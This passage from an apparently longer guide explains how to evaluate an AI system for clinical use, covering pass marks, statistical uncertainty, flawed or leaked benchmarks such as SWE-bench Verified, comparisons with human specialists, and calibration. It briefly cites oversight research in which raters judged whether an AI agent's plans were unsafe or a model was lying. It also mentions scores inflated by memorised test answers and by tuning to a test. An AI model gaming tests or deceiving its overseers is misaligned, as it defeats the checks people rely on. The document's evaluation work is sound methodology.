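The clinic also needs a pass mark, the lowest score at which it will treat the model as competent. NCME's *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a teaching text from an American measurement council, quotes Kane's distinction between a performance standard, which is the lowest level of performance adequate for some purpose, and a passing score, which is a point on the exam's scale. Someone has to decide which score corresponds to that level of performance.

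Licensing bodies often set the pass mark by the Angoff method. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* reports its use for Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam, and Babcock's *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams* describes its use by the American Board of Radiology. A panel of judges first agrees on what a barely competent candidate is like. Each judge then estimates, for every question, the probability that such a candidate would answer it correctly. A judge who finds this hard can imagine 100 such candidates and estimate how many would answer correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the pass mark.

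With three judges and five questions, the calculation might look like this:

| Question about | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to take metformin | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Recognising low blood sugar | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Storing insulin | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Changing a dose in kidney disease | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A rare drug interaction | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
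| Total | 3.70 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.50 |

The pass mark is 3.5 out of 5, or 70%, so a candidate needs four right answers. Ricker takes the standard deviation of the judges' totals as the standard error of the mark, which here is 0.17 of a question, or about 3.5 percentage points. This estimate is cautious because the average of three judges' totals should vary less than a single judge's total.

Different methods can give very different results on the same exam. George, Haque and Oyebode (2006), in *Standard setting*, set the pass mark in two ways for a psychiatry paper sat by 78 medical students. All 78 passed with an Angoff mark of 58%, but only 66 passed with a relative mark, set one standard deviation below the students' average. The Angoff method isn't always more lenient. They also cite a study in which it failed 56.5% of candidates and the relative method failed 10.1%. When three of their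 judges repeated the Angoff ratings six months later, the new ratings correlated only moderately with the old ones, at 0.59 to 0.74. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it practically impossible to estimate, as the Angoff method requires, how a minimally acceptable person would do on each question.

The clinic could use a simpler pass mark. Suppose that the Angoff estimates for the whole 200-question paper also average 70%, that the median practising pharmacist scores 82%, and that a manager proposes 75%. The manager's figure takes no account of difficulty, so replacing twenty hard questions with easy ones would lower the standard. The median adjusts for difficulty because pharmacists also score lower on harder papers, and some proposals for licensing AI systems would use it. But it also depends on who sits the exam. A median pass mark would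 fail about half of the group it was taken from, even if everyone in that group were competent, and the median of a group of laypeople would be very low.

The Angoff mark has the best rationale of the three, but it relies on judges knowing what borderline candidates are like. Judges have taught such people, but have no comparable experience of borderline language models. Adding up the scores also lets a candidate make up for weakness on one question with strength on another. A model that answers the other four questions in the table but cannot recognise low blood sugar gets 4 out of 5 and passes. Few human candidates would know a rare drug interaction and miss low blood sugar, so examiners can usually ignore this possibility, but the clinic can't when it tests a model. It could set a separate, higher mark for the questions on which a mistake is dangerous, using the kind of cost ratio derived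 in the previous section. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework mostly by Google employees, similarly recommends setting thresholds by the clinical risk of each application and rejects universal cutoffs.

### What a passing score proves

A different 200 questions would have produced a different score, so the model's 85% is only an estimate. If the questions are independent, its standard error is

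√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.025

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or 5 percentage points, in each direction, so the model's long-run score on questions of this kind could plausibly be anything from 80% to 90%. The model clearly beats the Angoff mark of 70% and the manager's 75%, but does not clearly beat the pharmacists' median of 82%.

The clinic could require the whole interval to lie above the mark. With a mark of 82%, the model would need 174 right answers out of 200. But a model whose true score is 85% would reach 174 only about a quarter of the time. The exam would need about 1,100 questions to give such a model an 80% chance of passing.

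These figures assume that answers to different questions are independent. If the examination consists of 40 patient cases with five questions each, and answers about the same case correlate at 0.2, the margin grows from 5 points to 6.6. The pass mark may also be uncertain. If it has a standard error of 3.5 points, as in the Angoff example, the gap between score and pass mark has a standard error of about 4.3, and only a gap of more than 8 points would be clear. An institution can avoid uncertainty in the pass mark by treating it as a policy choice, but it then has to defend that choice. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

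### Faults in the examination

The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. Leaked questions can raise the score by several points without widening the interval. If a quarter of the clinic's questions had been in the model's training data and it remembered all the answers, a model that could answer 80% of new questions would score 85%. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) faced this risk because the exams and their solutions were public. It retested the best models after rewording the questions in ways that should not affect a model's success. A lower score after rewording suggests memorisation, but an unchanged score doesn't rule it out, since a model may remember the substance of an answer. It is safer to write new questions after the developer has finished training and to keep them private.

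Errors in the answer key usually lower the score instead. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that is always right will score 90%, and a model that scores 85% may answer about 94% of the questions correctly. The remedy is to have several specialists check the key independently, starting with the questions that the best candidates miss. They should also check a sample of the questions that candidates get right, because a model can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

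Multiple-choice questions reward guessing. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will average 85%. It may also exploit patterns in the options. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that scores can change when testers reorder the answers. The clinic can shuffle the options, or show the model the options without the question and see how far it scores above the 25% expected from guessing. Better still, it can ask for free answers, which is how nurses will use the model, although somebody then has to mark them.

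A developer can tune a system to the test even if no questions leak. Suppose a developer tries five versions of a model, each with a true score of 80%, on the 200-question exam. Each has about a 27% chance of reaching 82% by luck. If their results are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one will. The clinic could make the same mistake by rewriting the model's instructions until it passes. Both can avoid this by developing the system on practice questions and keeping back a final paper that it sits once. It is less clear how much tuning inflates published scores. Scores on the rebuilt ImageNet dropped less for newer models, so the team that rebuilt it attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the photographs rather than to tuning.

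The last fault is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when nobody can reliably tell the top models apart and their scores are near the highest observed. They classified nearly half of 60 benchmarks as saturated, with higher rates among older ones. Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better. Keeping the test data private seemed to make little difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 were private. Saturation is a serious problem for someone choosing between the best models, and the remedy is to write harder questions or retire the benchmark. It matters less to an overseer who only needs to know whether a model is good enough, because if the exam is valid, several models may have passed it.

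### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which for a time was a standard measure of how well AI systems write software, had most of these faults. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem that users reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and the report and has to fix the problem. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark, after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks.

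In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by flaws in the tasks. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

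In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task description, so a programmer who fixed the problem but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. For example, one task had tests for three bugs but described only one.

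To check whether tasks had leaked, OpenAI also had GPT-5 prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some of the tasks. This shows that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores.

OpenAI's engineers considered about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, flawed, so a model that solved every sound task and failed all the flawed ones would score about 84%. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a top score of 97% in September 2026. If that covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. The score alone doesn't show whether the model remembered the solutions, became good at guessing what the tests required, or passed because the flawed tasks were easier than OpenAI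 thought.

The tests also passed some fixes that they should have failed. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed fixes that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) points out more generally that a score is no evidence about parts of the work that the scoring does not check. An overseer therefore can't repair the score just by adding back the points that models lost to bad tests.

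The score also depended on the software around the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch AI upgraded its testing set-up, which includes the tools a model can use and limits on how much text it can process. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, even though three reviewers had checked each one. OpenAI recommended another public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder leaks, and said it would invest in private tasks with trained human graders.

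### Why a licensing exam says less about a machine

A medical licensing exam could have none of these faults and still be a poor guide to whether a machine can practise medicine. New doctors must do many things that no written exam tests, such as noticing that a patient is confused or realising when to call a senior colleague. Examiners accept this because, in people who have been through medical school, such skills tend to come with the knowledge the exam tests. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) note in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that examiners have refined these exams over decades by observing human candidates, and they see no compelling reason to assume that the exams serve the same purpose for language models.

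Suppose 80% of human candidates have the practical skills, and that 95% of those with the skills pass the exam, compared with 20% of those without them. By Bayes' rule, someone who passes has a 95% chance of having the skills. But if language models pass 95% of the time whether or not they have the skills, because they were trained on so many textbooks, a pass gives the overseer no evidence about those skills. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that training on material resembling intelligence tests removes the correlations that make those tests predictive in people.

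Sühr and colleagues want testers to check for "measurement invariance" before they interpret a machine's score as they would a person's. A simple model of an exam is

score on question i = αᵢ + λᵢ × ability + noise

where αᵢ is a baseline and λᵢ is how strongly the question reflects the underlying ability. Testers fit this model separately to people's answers and to machines' answers. If the values of λᵢ differ, equal totals need not mean equal ability. Sühr and colleagues conclude that people should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specific to AI.

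That conclusion seems too strong for the clinic's purposes. A wrong dose in answer to an exam question is an error, whatever the question reveals about the model's underlying ability. An exam is still good evidence about the kinds of question it contains, but it becomes misleading when someone uses it as evidence about everything else a licensed person can do.

One reply is that broad examinations with new questions narrow this gap, and there is evidence that skills are correlated in machines too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor, an inferred general ability, accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found a similar pattern across 12 benchmarks, four of them meant to resemble paid professional work. Every pair correlated positively,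 with an average correlation of 0.79. So a model that does well on a wide range of new questions will probably do well on another written test.

But this general factor partly reflects when models were released. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the factor, as one would expect if newer models are better at nearly everything. Using several factors instead of one also gave slightly better predictions of a model's score on a benchmark it had not yet taken, though the improvement depended on the statistical method. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding benchmark and a test of hard general knowledge, although some of its correlations rest on as few as five models. All these studies compare benchmarks only with each other, so they can't show that any of the scores predict performance at work.

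Alaa and colleagues propose testing this directly by matching exam questions with the records of similar real patients and checking whether a model that does well on the questions also diagnoses the patients correctly. In their first experiments with clinical data, they found significant gaps in popular medical benchmarks. The eye clinic could similarly collect a few hundred questions that nurses have asked, have pharmacists answer them, and test several models on both these questions and the exam. If exam scores predict accuracy on the nurses' questions, the clinic can keep using the exam as an easy check whenever the model changes. If they don't, it should use the nurses' questions as its exam.

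## Comparing the system with human specialists

The clinic's model scored 85% on the pharmacist's paper, and the median practising pharmacist scored 82%. The 82% is a specialist baseline, which is the measured performance of qualified people on the same tasks under stated conditions. If the clinic wants to claim that the model is as good as a pharmacist, the baseline matters as much as the model's score, and small choices can change it a lot. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), specialists with doctorates scored 65% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, or 74% after discounting mistakes that they had identified themselves. A developer whose model scored 70% could truthfully report that it scored above or below the experts, depending on which baseline the developer used.

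### Choosing the specialists and their conditions

The clinic first has to decide who counts as a specialist. A hospital pharmacist who advises a diabetes ward and a pharmacist who registered last month are both qualified, but they would probably get different scores. The sensible choice is whoever the nurses would otherwise ask. Developers can be vaguer about who their human comparison group is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites a complaint by Wei and colleagues (2025) that reports on AI models may claim scores "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were.

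Asking more questions can't make up for testing too few specialists. If pharmacists' long-run scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of four pharmacists has a standard error of 2 points even if they answer thousands of questions. Reducing that error to 1 point takes sixteen pharmacists.

Pharmacists look things up at work, so a closed-book test would understate how well they do the job. The same test would lower a current model's score much less. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research problems in theoretical physics. Without web access, the best agent's score fell only from 98% to 92%, and the runner-up stayed at 92%. Yet a human could not have solved one of the problems without the background paper, because the problem's notation makes no sense without it.

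Time and pay affect how hard people try. A pharmacist who answers 200 questions unpaid at the end of a shift gives the system a low score to beat. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared AI systems with machine-learning researchers, took more care than most such comparisons and paid each researcher for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before the test began.

Graders should not know which answers came from the system, since some will favour their own profession and others will be impressed by the technology. Hiding the labels may not be enough if a model has a recognisable style. Specialist graders are also expensive, so investigators increasingly use another AI model as the judge. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), an AI judge reached the same verdict as human experts on 23 of 32 pieces of professional work (72%), but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%.

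*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) reports a closer match for work on financial models. Its AI judge agreed with the consensus of three experts on 86.7% of 460 cases, while the experts agreed with each other on 89.4%. This comparison slightly understates the gap between the judge and the experts, because an expert will agree with a consensus that includes their own vote more often than with another expert.

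STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, covers most of these choices. They wrote it for tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents, but little in the part on human baselines is specific to that subject. A developer that uses a human baseline should:

- describe the people and how it recruited them;
- give their scores, and any differences between their test and the AI system's;
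- explain how it elicited their performance.

A developer without a baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible, and offer another comparison. A developer that used human graders should report who they were, how they worked, and how far they agreed. A developer that used an AI grader should name the underlying model and say whether anyone compared its verdicts with those of people or other AI graders. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could comply fully and still use a weak baseline.

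### The average, the best or a panel

Even with the specialists' scores in hand, the clinic has to decide which of them the model must beat. Suppose pharmacists' long-run scores average 82%, again with a standard deviation of 4 points. On a 200-question paper, luck adds a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so observed scores have one of about 4.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of several pharmacists will on average do as follows:

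| Pharmacists tested | Best score on this paper | The same person's score on a new paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| 3 | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| 10 | 89.4% | 87.1% |

A model that scores 85% does better than the average pharmacist, about as well as the best of two, and worse than the best of three. The last column is lower because the top scorer was probably lucky as well as good. To find out how good the best pharmacist is, an investigator should therefore retest that person on new questions.

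The standard for the system rises much further if the investigator compares it with the best human answer to each question. Two pharmacists who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, will give at least one right answer on 96% of questions. But a nurse who consulted both could not get 96% accuracy without knowing which one to believe when they disagreed.

A majority vote is a more realistic way to combine people's judgments. Three such pharmacists would be right by majority vote 89.6% of the time if their errors were independent. Real panels gain less because their members make the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), members of the public checked the accuracy of sentences that an AI model had written. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, with about five and a half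 ratings per sentence. Five raters with independent errors would have reached about 90%.

The right comparison depends on what the system would replace. If a nurse with a question would otherwise call whichever pharmacist is on duty, the clinic should compare the system with the average pharmacist. A hospital that sends difficult scans to a panel should compare the system with that panel. Comparison with the best specialist is appropriate when someone claims that the system surpasses human experts, or when everyone can already consult that specialist.

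### Superiority and non-inferiority

Investigators use a superiority test to show that a system is better than the specialists, and a non-inferiority test to show that it is not much worse. Before a non-inferiority study begins, they must set a number for how much worse the system can be and still be acceptable, called the non-inferiority margin.

Suppose the clinic collects 1,000 questions that nurses have asked, sets a margin of 5 percentage points, and gives each question both to the model and to a pharmacist drawn at random from a large pool. The results are:

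| | Pharmacist right | Pharmacist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 750 | 90 |
| Model wrong | 100 | 60 |

The model is right on 84% of questions and the pharmacists on 85%, a difference of −1 point. Only the 190 questions that exactly one of them got right affect this difference, and its standard error is about

√190 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.7 to +1.7 points. All of it lies above the non-inferiority margin of −5, so the model is non-inferior. The interval includes zero, so the clinic has not shown that either the model or the specialists are better. The model would have failed the test with a margin of 3 points, so anyone who chose the margin after seeing the results could have produced either verdict.

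A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that a system is as good as the specialists, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. If the clinic had asked only 200 questions and found the same proportions, the interval would run from −7 to +5 points, so the difference would still not be significant, but the model could be 7 points worse. A small study is more likely to find no significant difference and less likely to pass a non-inferiority test. If the model and the pharmacists are in fact equally accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 19% of questions, the clinic needs about 600 questions for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, and about 15,000 with a margin of 1 point.

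A margin of 5 points allows up to 50 extra wrong answers per 1,000 questions, so the clinic should be able to say what it gets in return, such as answers at night when no pharmacist is on duty. Without such a benefit, there seems to be little reason to accept any shortfall. A system can also stay within an overall margin while making dangerous errors more often, so those errors need a separate test.

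A carelessly run comparison makes it easier for a system to pass. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and the answer key is wrong on 10% of them, in ways unrelated to anybody's mistakes. A true shortfall of 6 points will then look like 4.8, so with a margin of 5 points, a system that should have failed may pass. Testing pharmacists when they are tired also makes the shortfall look smaller. If only the first version is compared with the pharmacists and each later version with the one before it, with a 5-point margin each time, the third version could be 15 points worse than the pharmacists, so the clinic should keep comparing new versions with people.

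### When the specialists are wrong

These comparisons assume that someone knows the right answers. Often the only answers available are the specialists' own, so a study measures how often the system agrees with them.

If a specialist's answers are used as the answer key, a system loses marks when it is right and the specialist is wrong, and it can get full marks only by repeating the specialist's mistakes. Suppose a specialist is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions and a system agrees with that specialist on 90%. Either could be wrong when they disagree, so the system's accuracy could be anything from 75% to 95%. High agreement does show that replacing the specialist with the system would change few decisions, which may be all an overseer wants to know, but it can't show that the system is better.

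For TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for unpublished problems with answers that are easy to check and hard to guess, and collected 50 across 11 areas of theoretical physics. Most require applying known techniques to a new case. The investigators estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI. Each agent, a language model with software that lets it use tools, got one attempt per problem and no hints. Most problems had an eight-hour limit.

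With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, for an average of less than $3 each. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two models with downloadable weights solved 27 and 21. Astra at first appeared to have got several more problems wrong, but the investigators went back to the specialists and found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In each case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

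The one problem that no agent solved required working backwards from a curve to an equation that could have produced it. Its wording was slightly imprecise, and the person who set it knew things the agents did not.

The study has no standard specialist baseline, because no second group of physicists attempted the problems, but the errors in the answer key provide a rough one. If "several" means at least three, the specialists' first solutions were right on at most 47 of the 50 problems, even though they had chosen the problems themselves, in some cases with help from AI tools. This is good evidence that Astra matches specialists on concrete calculations, though with only 50 problems its long-run score could be anywhere from about 90% to over 99%. The physicists consider such calculations a late stage of research. In their experience, current agents are worse at choosing interesting problems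 and at switching to a more tractable one when they get stuck.

An overseer can use the same procedure on a smaller scale. When the system and the specialist disagree, someone who doesn't know which of them gave which answer should work out the right one. That person should also check a sample of the answers that match, as with any answer key.

### TasteVal and the best of several experts

TasteVal does have a demanding specialist baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure how well AI systems choose experiments in machine-learning research separately from how well they write code, so they divided the work between two roles. The "Researcher", the person or model under test, describes an experiment in words. The "Coder", always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the results, without being told whether the Researcher is human.

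The investigators keep all eight tasks private, but they published a similar example in which the Researcher has to select text in nine languages for training a small language model. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

The investigators recruited 24 researchers with experience relevant to the tasks, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two researchers attempted each task, with the same Coder and limits as the models. The researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The baseline for each task is the best human attempt.

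The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the experts' best attempt needed 20 hours of computing to reach some score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. A second measure, the performance multiplier, compares final scores regardless of how quickly anyone reached them. On that scale a naive solution scores 0 and the best human attempt 1. Each model made six attempts per task, and these are some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals:

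| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best human attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

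Opus 5.5 passed a superiority test on both measures. It matched the experts' results with less than half the computing, although its final results were only about 14% better. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra probably beat the baseline too, but their intervals include 1. The intervals are wide mainly because there were only eight tasks and the models' results varied greatly between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, and the investigators left it out of those two models' averages. Recalculating all the scores on the other seven tasks made little difference.

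The comparison favours the humans because it sets the best result from two or more people on each task against a model's average over six attempts. Human attempts also had much larger budgets, costing $9,123 on average, including salary, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5.

Some features of the study favour the models. The tasks have a clear score and quick feedback, which real research often lacks. When the investigators hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This drop is not statistically significant with four tasks, and no humans attempted the harder version, so the experts might also have done worse. The experts also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. A monitor rejected 5.6 of their proposals per attempt, mostly because they were underspecified, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Rejections used no computing time,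 so Jaffe and Sherburn don't regard them as clear evidence that the experts underperformed.

The experts were still better at some things. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An overseer who saw only the multipliers would miss this weakness, which could matter a lot in a field where false positives have serious consequences.

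TasteVal also shows how quickly a comparison can go out of date. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a result from nine months ago would understate the current models' multiplier by a factor of eight. Human scores stay valid longer, as long as the tasks remain secret, so an overseer can pay the specialists once and rerun only the system.

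### GDPval and ordinary professional work

Most specialists do work that has no numerical score, and OpenAI built GDPval to cover it. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each requires a document, spreadsheet or similar product typical of the job. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. According to Epoch AI, a grader who is an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled products, one by a model and one by a human expert, and ranks the two products.

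In 2025, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half the tasks. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 won or tied in 84.9% of comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%.

The 84.9% figure compares GPT-5.5 with a single professional's attempt, so it does not mean that the model would beat the best person in each occupation. It also counts ties as successes and doesn't measure how bad the losses are. An accountant whose reports were slightly better than a colleague's 85% of the time and disastrous the other 15% would not keep the job. Graders also had limited agreement with one another. Random disagreement pulls results towards 50%, so if that were the only source of error, the model's true advantage would probably be larger than the figure suggests. But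 a bias that all graders share, such as a preference for polished formatting, could mean the true advantage is smaller.

More recent results compare models mainly with each other. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports scores on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval from the testing company Artificial Analysis that uses Elo ratings, the system for ranking chess players. GPT-5.6 Sol is 254 points above GPT-5.5, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about four in five comparisons. It would presumably also do better than 84.9% against professionals, but an Elo gap between two models can't establish that. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol and took about half as many steps per task.

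### Specialists working with the system

Instead of choosing between the model and the pharmacist, the clinic could show the pharmacist the model's answer and let them overrule it. Together they could be less accurate than one of them alone, contrary to what many people assume. Researchers can only test this by adding a third arm to the study, in which specialists use the system.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors, summarised by Jain and colleagues, found that teams of people and AI systems often did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Teams were more likely to do better than either alone if the people were better than the AI system at the task, or if the system did only part of it.

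In the earlier example, the system is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and the doctor on 70%. Overriding the system raises accuracy only if the doctor is right in more than half of the cases they override. If the doctor chooses at random which disagreements to override, they will be right in only about a fifth of them. The doctor therefore needs to be good at recognizing when the system is wrong, but doesn't need to be more accurate than the system overall.

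One solution is to use the system's own confidence to choose which cases go to a person. Jain and colleagues tried this on 1,918 sentences. Their AI checker rated each sentence 50 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of ratings that agreed. The checker was right on 87.7% of all sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right only 60.5% of the time and the humans 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

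Assistance improved the result further only when it was limited to evidence. When raters saw the search results and quotations that the checker had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that they got nearly 40 more of the 280 sentences right. Raters who also saw the checker's explanation, verdict and confidence relied on it too much. As raters gained experience, however, the evidence stopped helping them and the more leading kinds of assistance did harm.

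A larger study also found that combining human and AI judgments could improve accuracy, but its methods did not achieve that gain. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. They chose tasks that both people and models find difficult. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI model on 65.3%. On 12.7% of items the raters were right and the model wrong, so always choosing the correct answer when the two differed would give 78.0% accuracy. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings, with several rules for choosing between the two answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of whichever of the raters or the model was more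 accurate alone.

Assistance made the raters less useful as a check on the model. Without help, they were right on 36.7% of the items that the model got wrong. When they saw the model's three leading answers, in random order and with reasons, their accuracy on those items fell to 20.6%. On items that the model got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it), so an average would have hidden the problem. Raters with this kind of help also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans, 81.2% compared with 89.7%.

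These raters were members of the public, and specialists may be better at noticing a model's mistakes, though the two studies don't settle how much better. The studies do suggest that a third arm should measure how many of the system's wrong answers people correct and how many of its right answers they change to wrong ones. Suppose the clinic's model is right on 85% of questions, and pharmacists who see its answers change 5% of the right ones to wrong ones. If they also correct 40% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises by 1.75 percentage points. If they correct only 20%, it falls by 1.25 points, and the clinic would do better to have them answer only the questions on which the model's confidence is low.

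## Testing whether its stated confidence can be relied on

Sending the low-confidence questions to a pharmacist helps only if the model is wrong more often when its confidence is low. The clinic's model was right on 840 of the nurses' 1,000 questions, but each nurse has to decide whether to act on a single answer. Suppose the model is right on 96% of the 700 answers it is most confident about and on 56% of the other 300. The nurse can act on an answer from the first group and phone a pharmacist about the rest. If the model is equally confident in every answer, the nurse knows only that the answer has a 16% chance of being wrong.

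How much confidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as the trouble of phoning the pharmacist, and the pharmacist would get the question right, the nurse should call whenever the chance of an error is above one in twenty. So the nurse should act on answers given with at least 95% confidence, provided the model is right 95% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%.

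### Calibration

A source is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes at 80% are true. (The Reflection rule, which tells people to adopt an expert's probability as their own, works only with a source like this.) Testers check calibration by sorting answers into bins according to the stated confidence, then comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The clinic's results might look like this:

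| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces the reliability diagram to work by Murphy and Winkler in 1977. The diagram plots the share of correct answers in each bin so that testers can compare it with the average confidence in that bin. This model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two.

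The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Here it is 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 points. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) also defines a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 10 points here.

ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins. If the clinic merges the two lower bins, the merged bin has an average confidence of 73.3% and 70% of its answers are right, so the ECE drops to 4.5 points even though the model's answers are the same. *Calibrate* (2022) warns that overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out in this way, and that small changes in the number of bins can transform the diagram.

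Small samples inflate expected calibration error (ECE). *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) explains that ECE counts a gap in either direction as an error, so chance differences add to it. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers at 80% confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 80% by about 7 points on average. With 2,000 answers, the average difference shrinks to 0.7 points. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) recommends letting an algorithm choose the bins so that the share right never falls as confidence rises, and measuring miscalibration as one component of the Brier score.

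### The Brier score and resolution

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. It is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a source gets the best expected score by stating what it really believes. If a source believes a claim is 70% likely and states p, its expected score is

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

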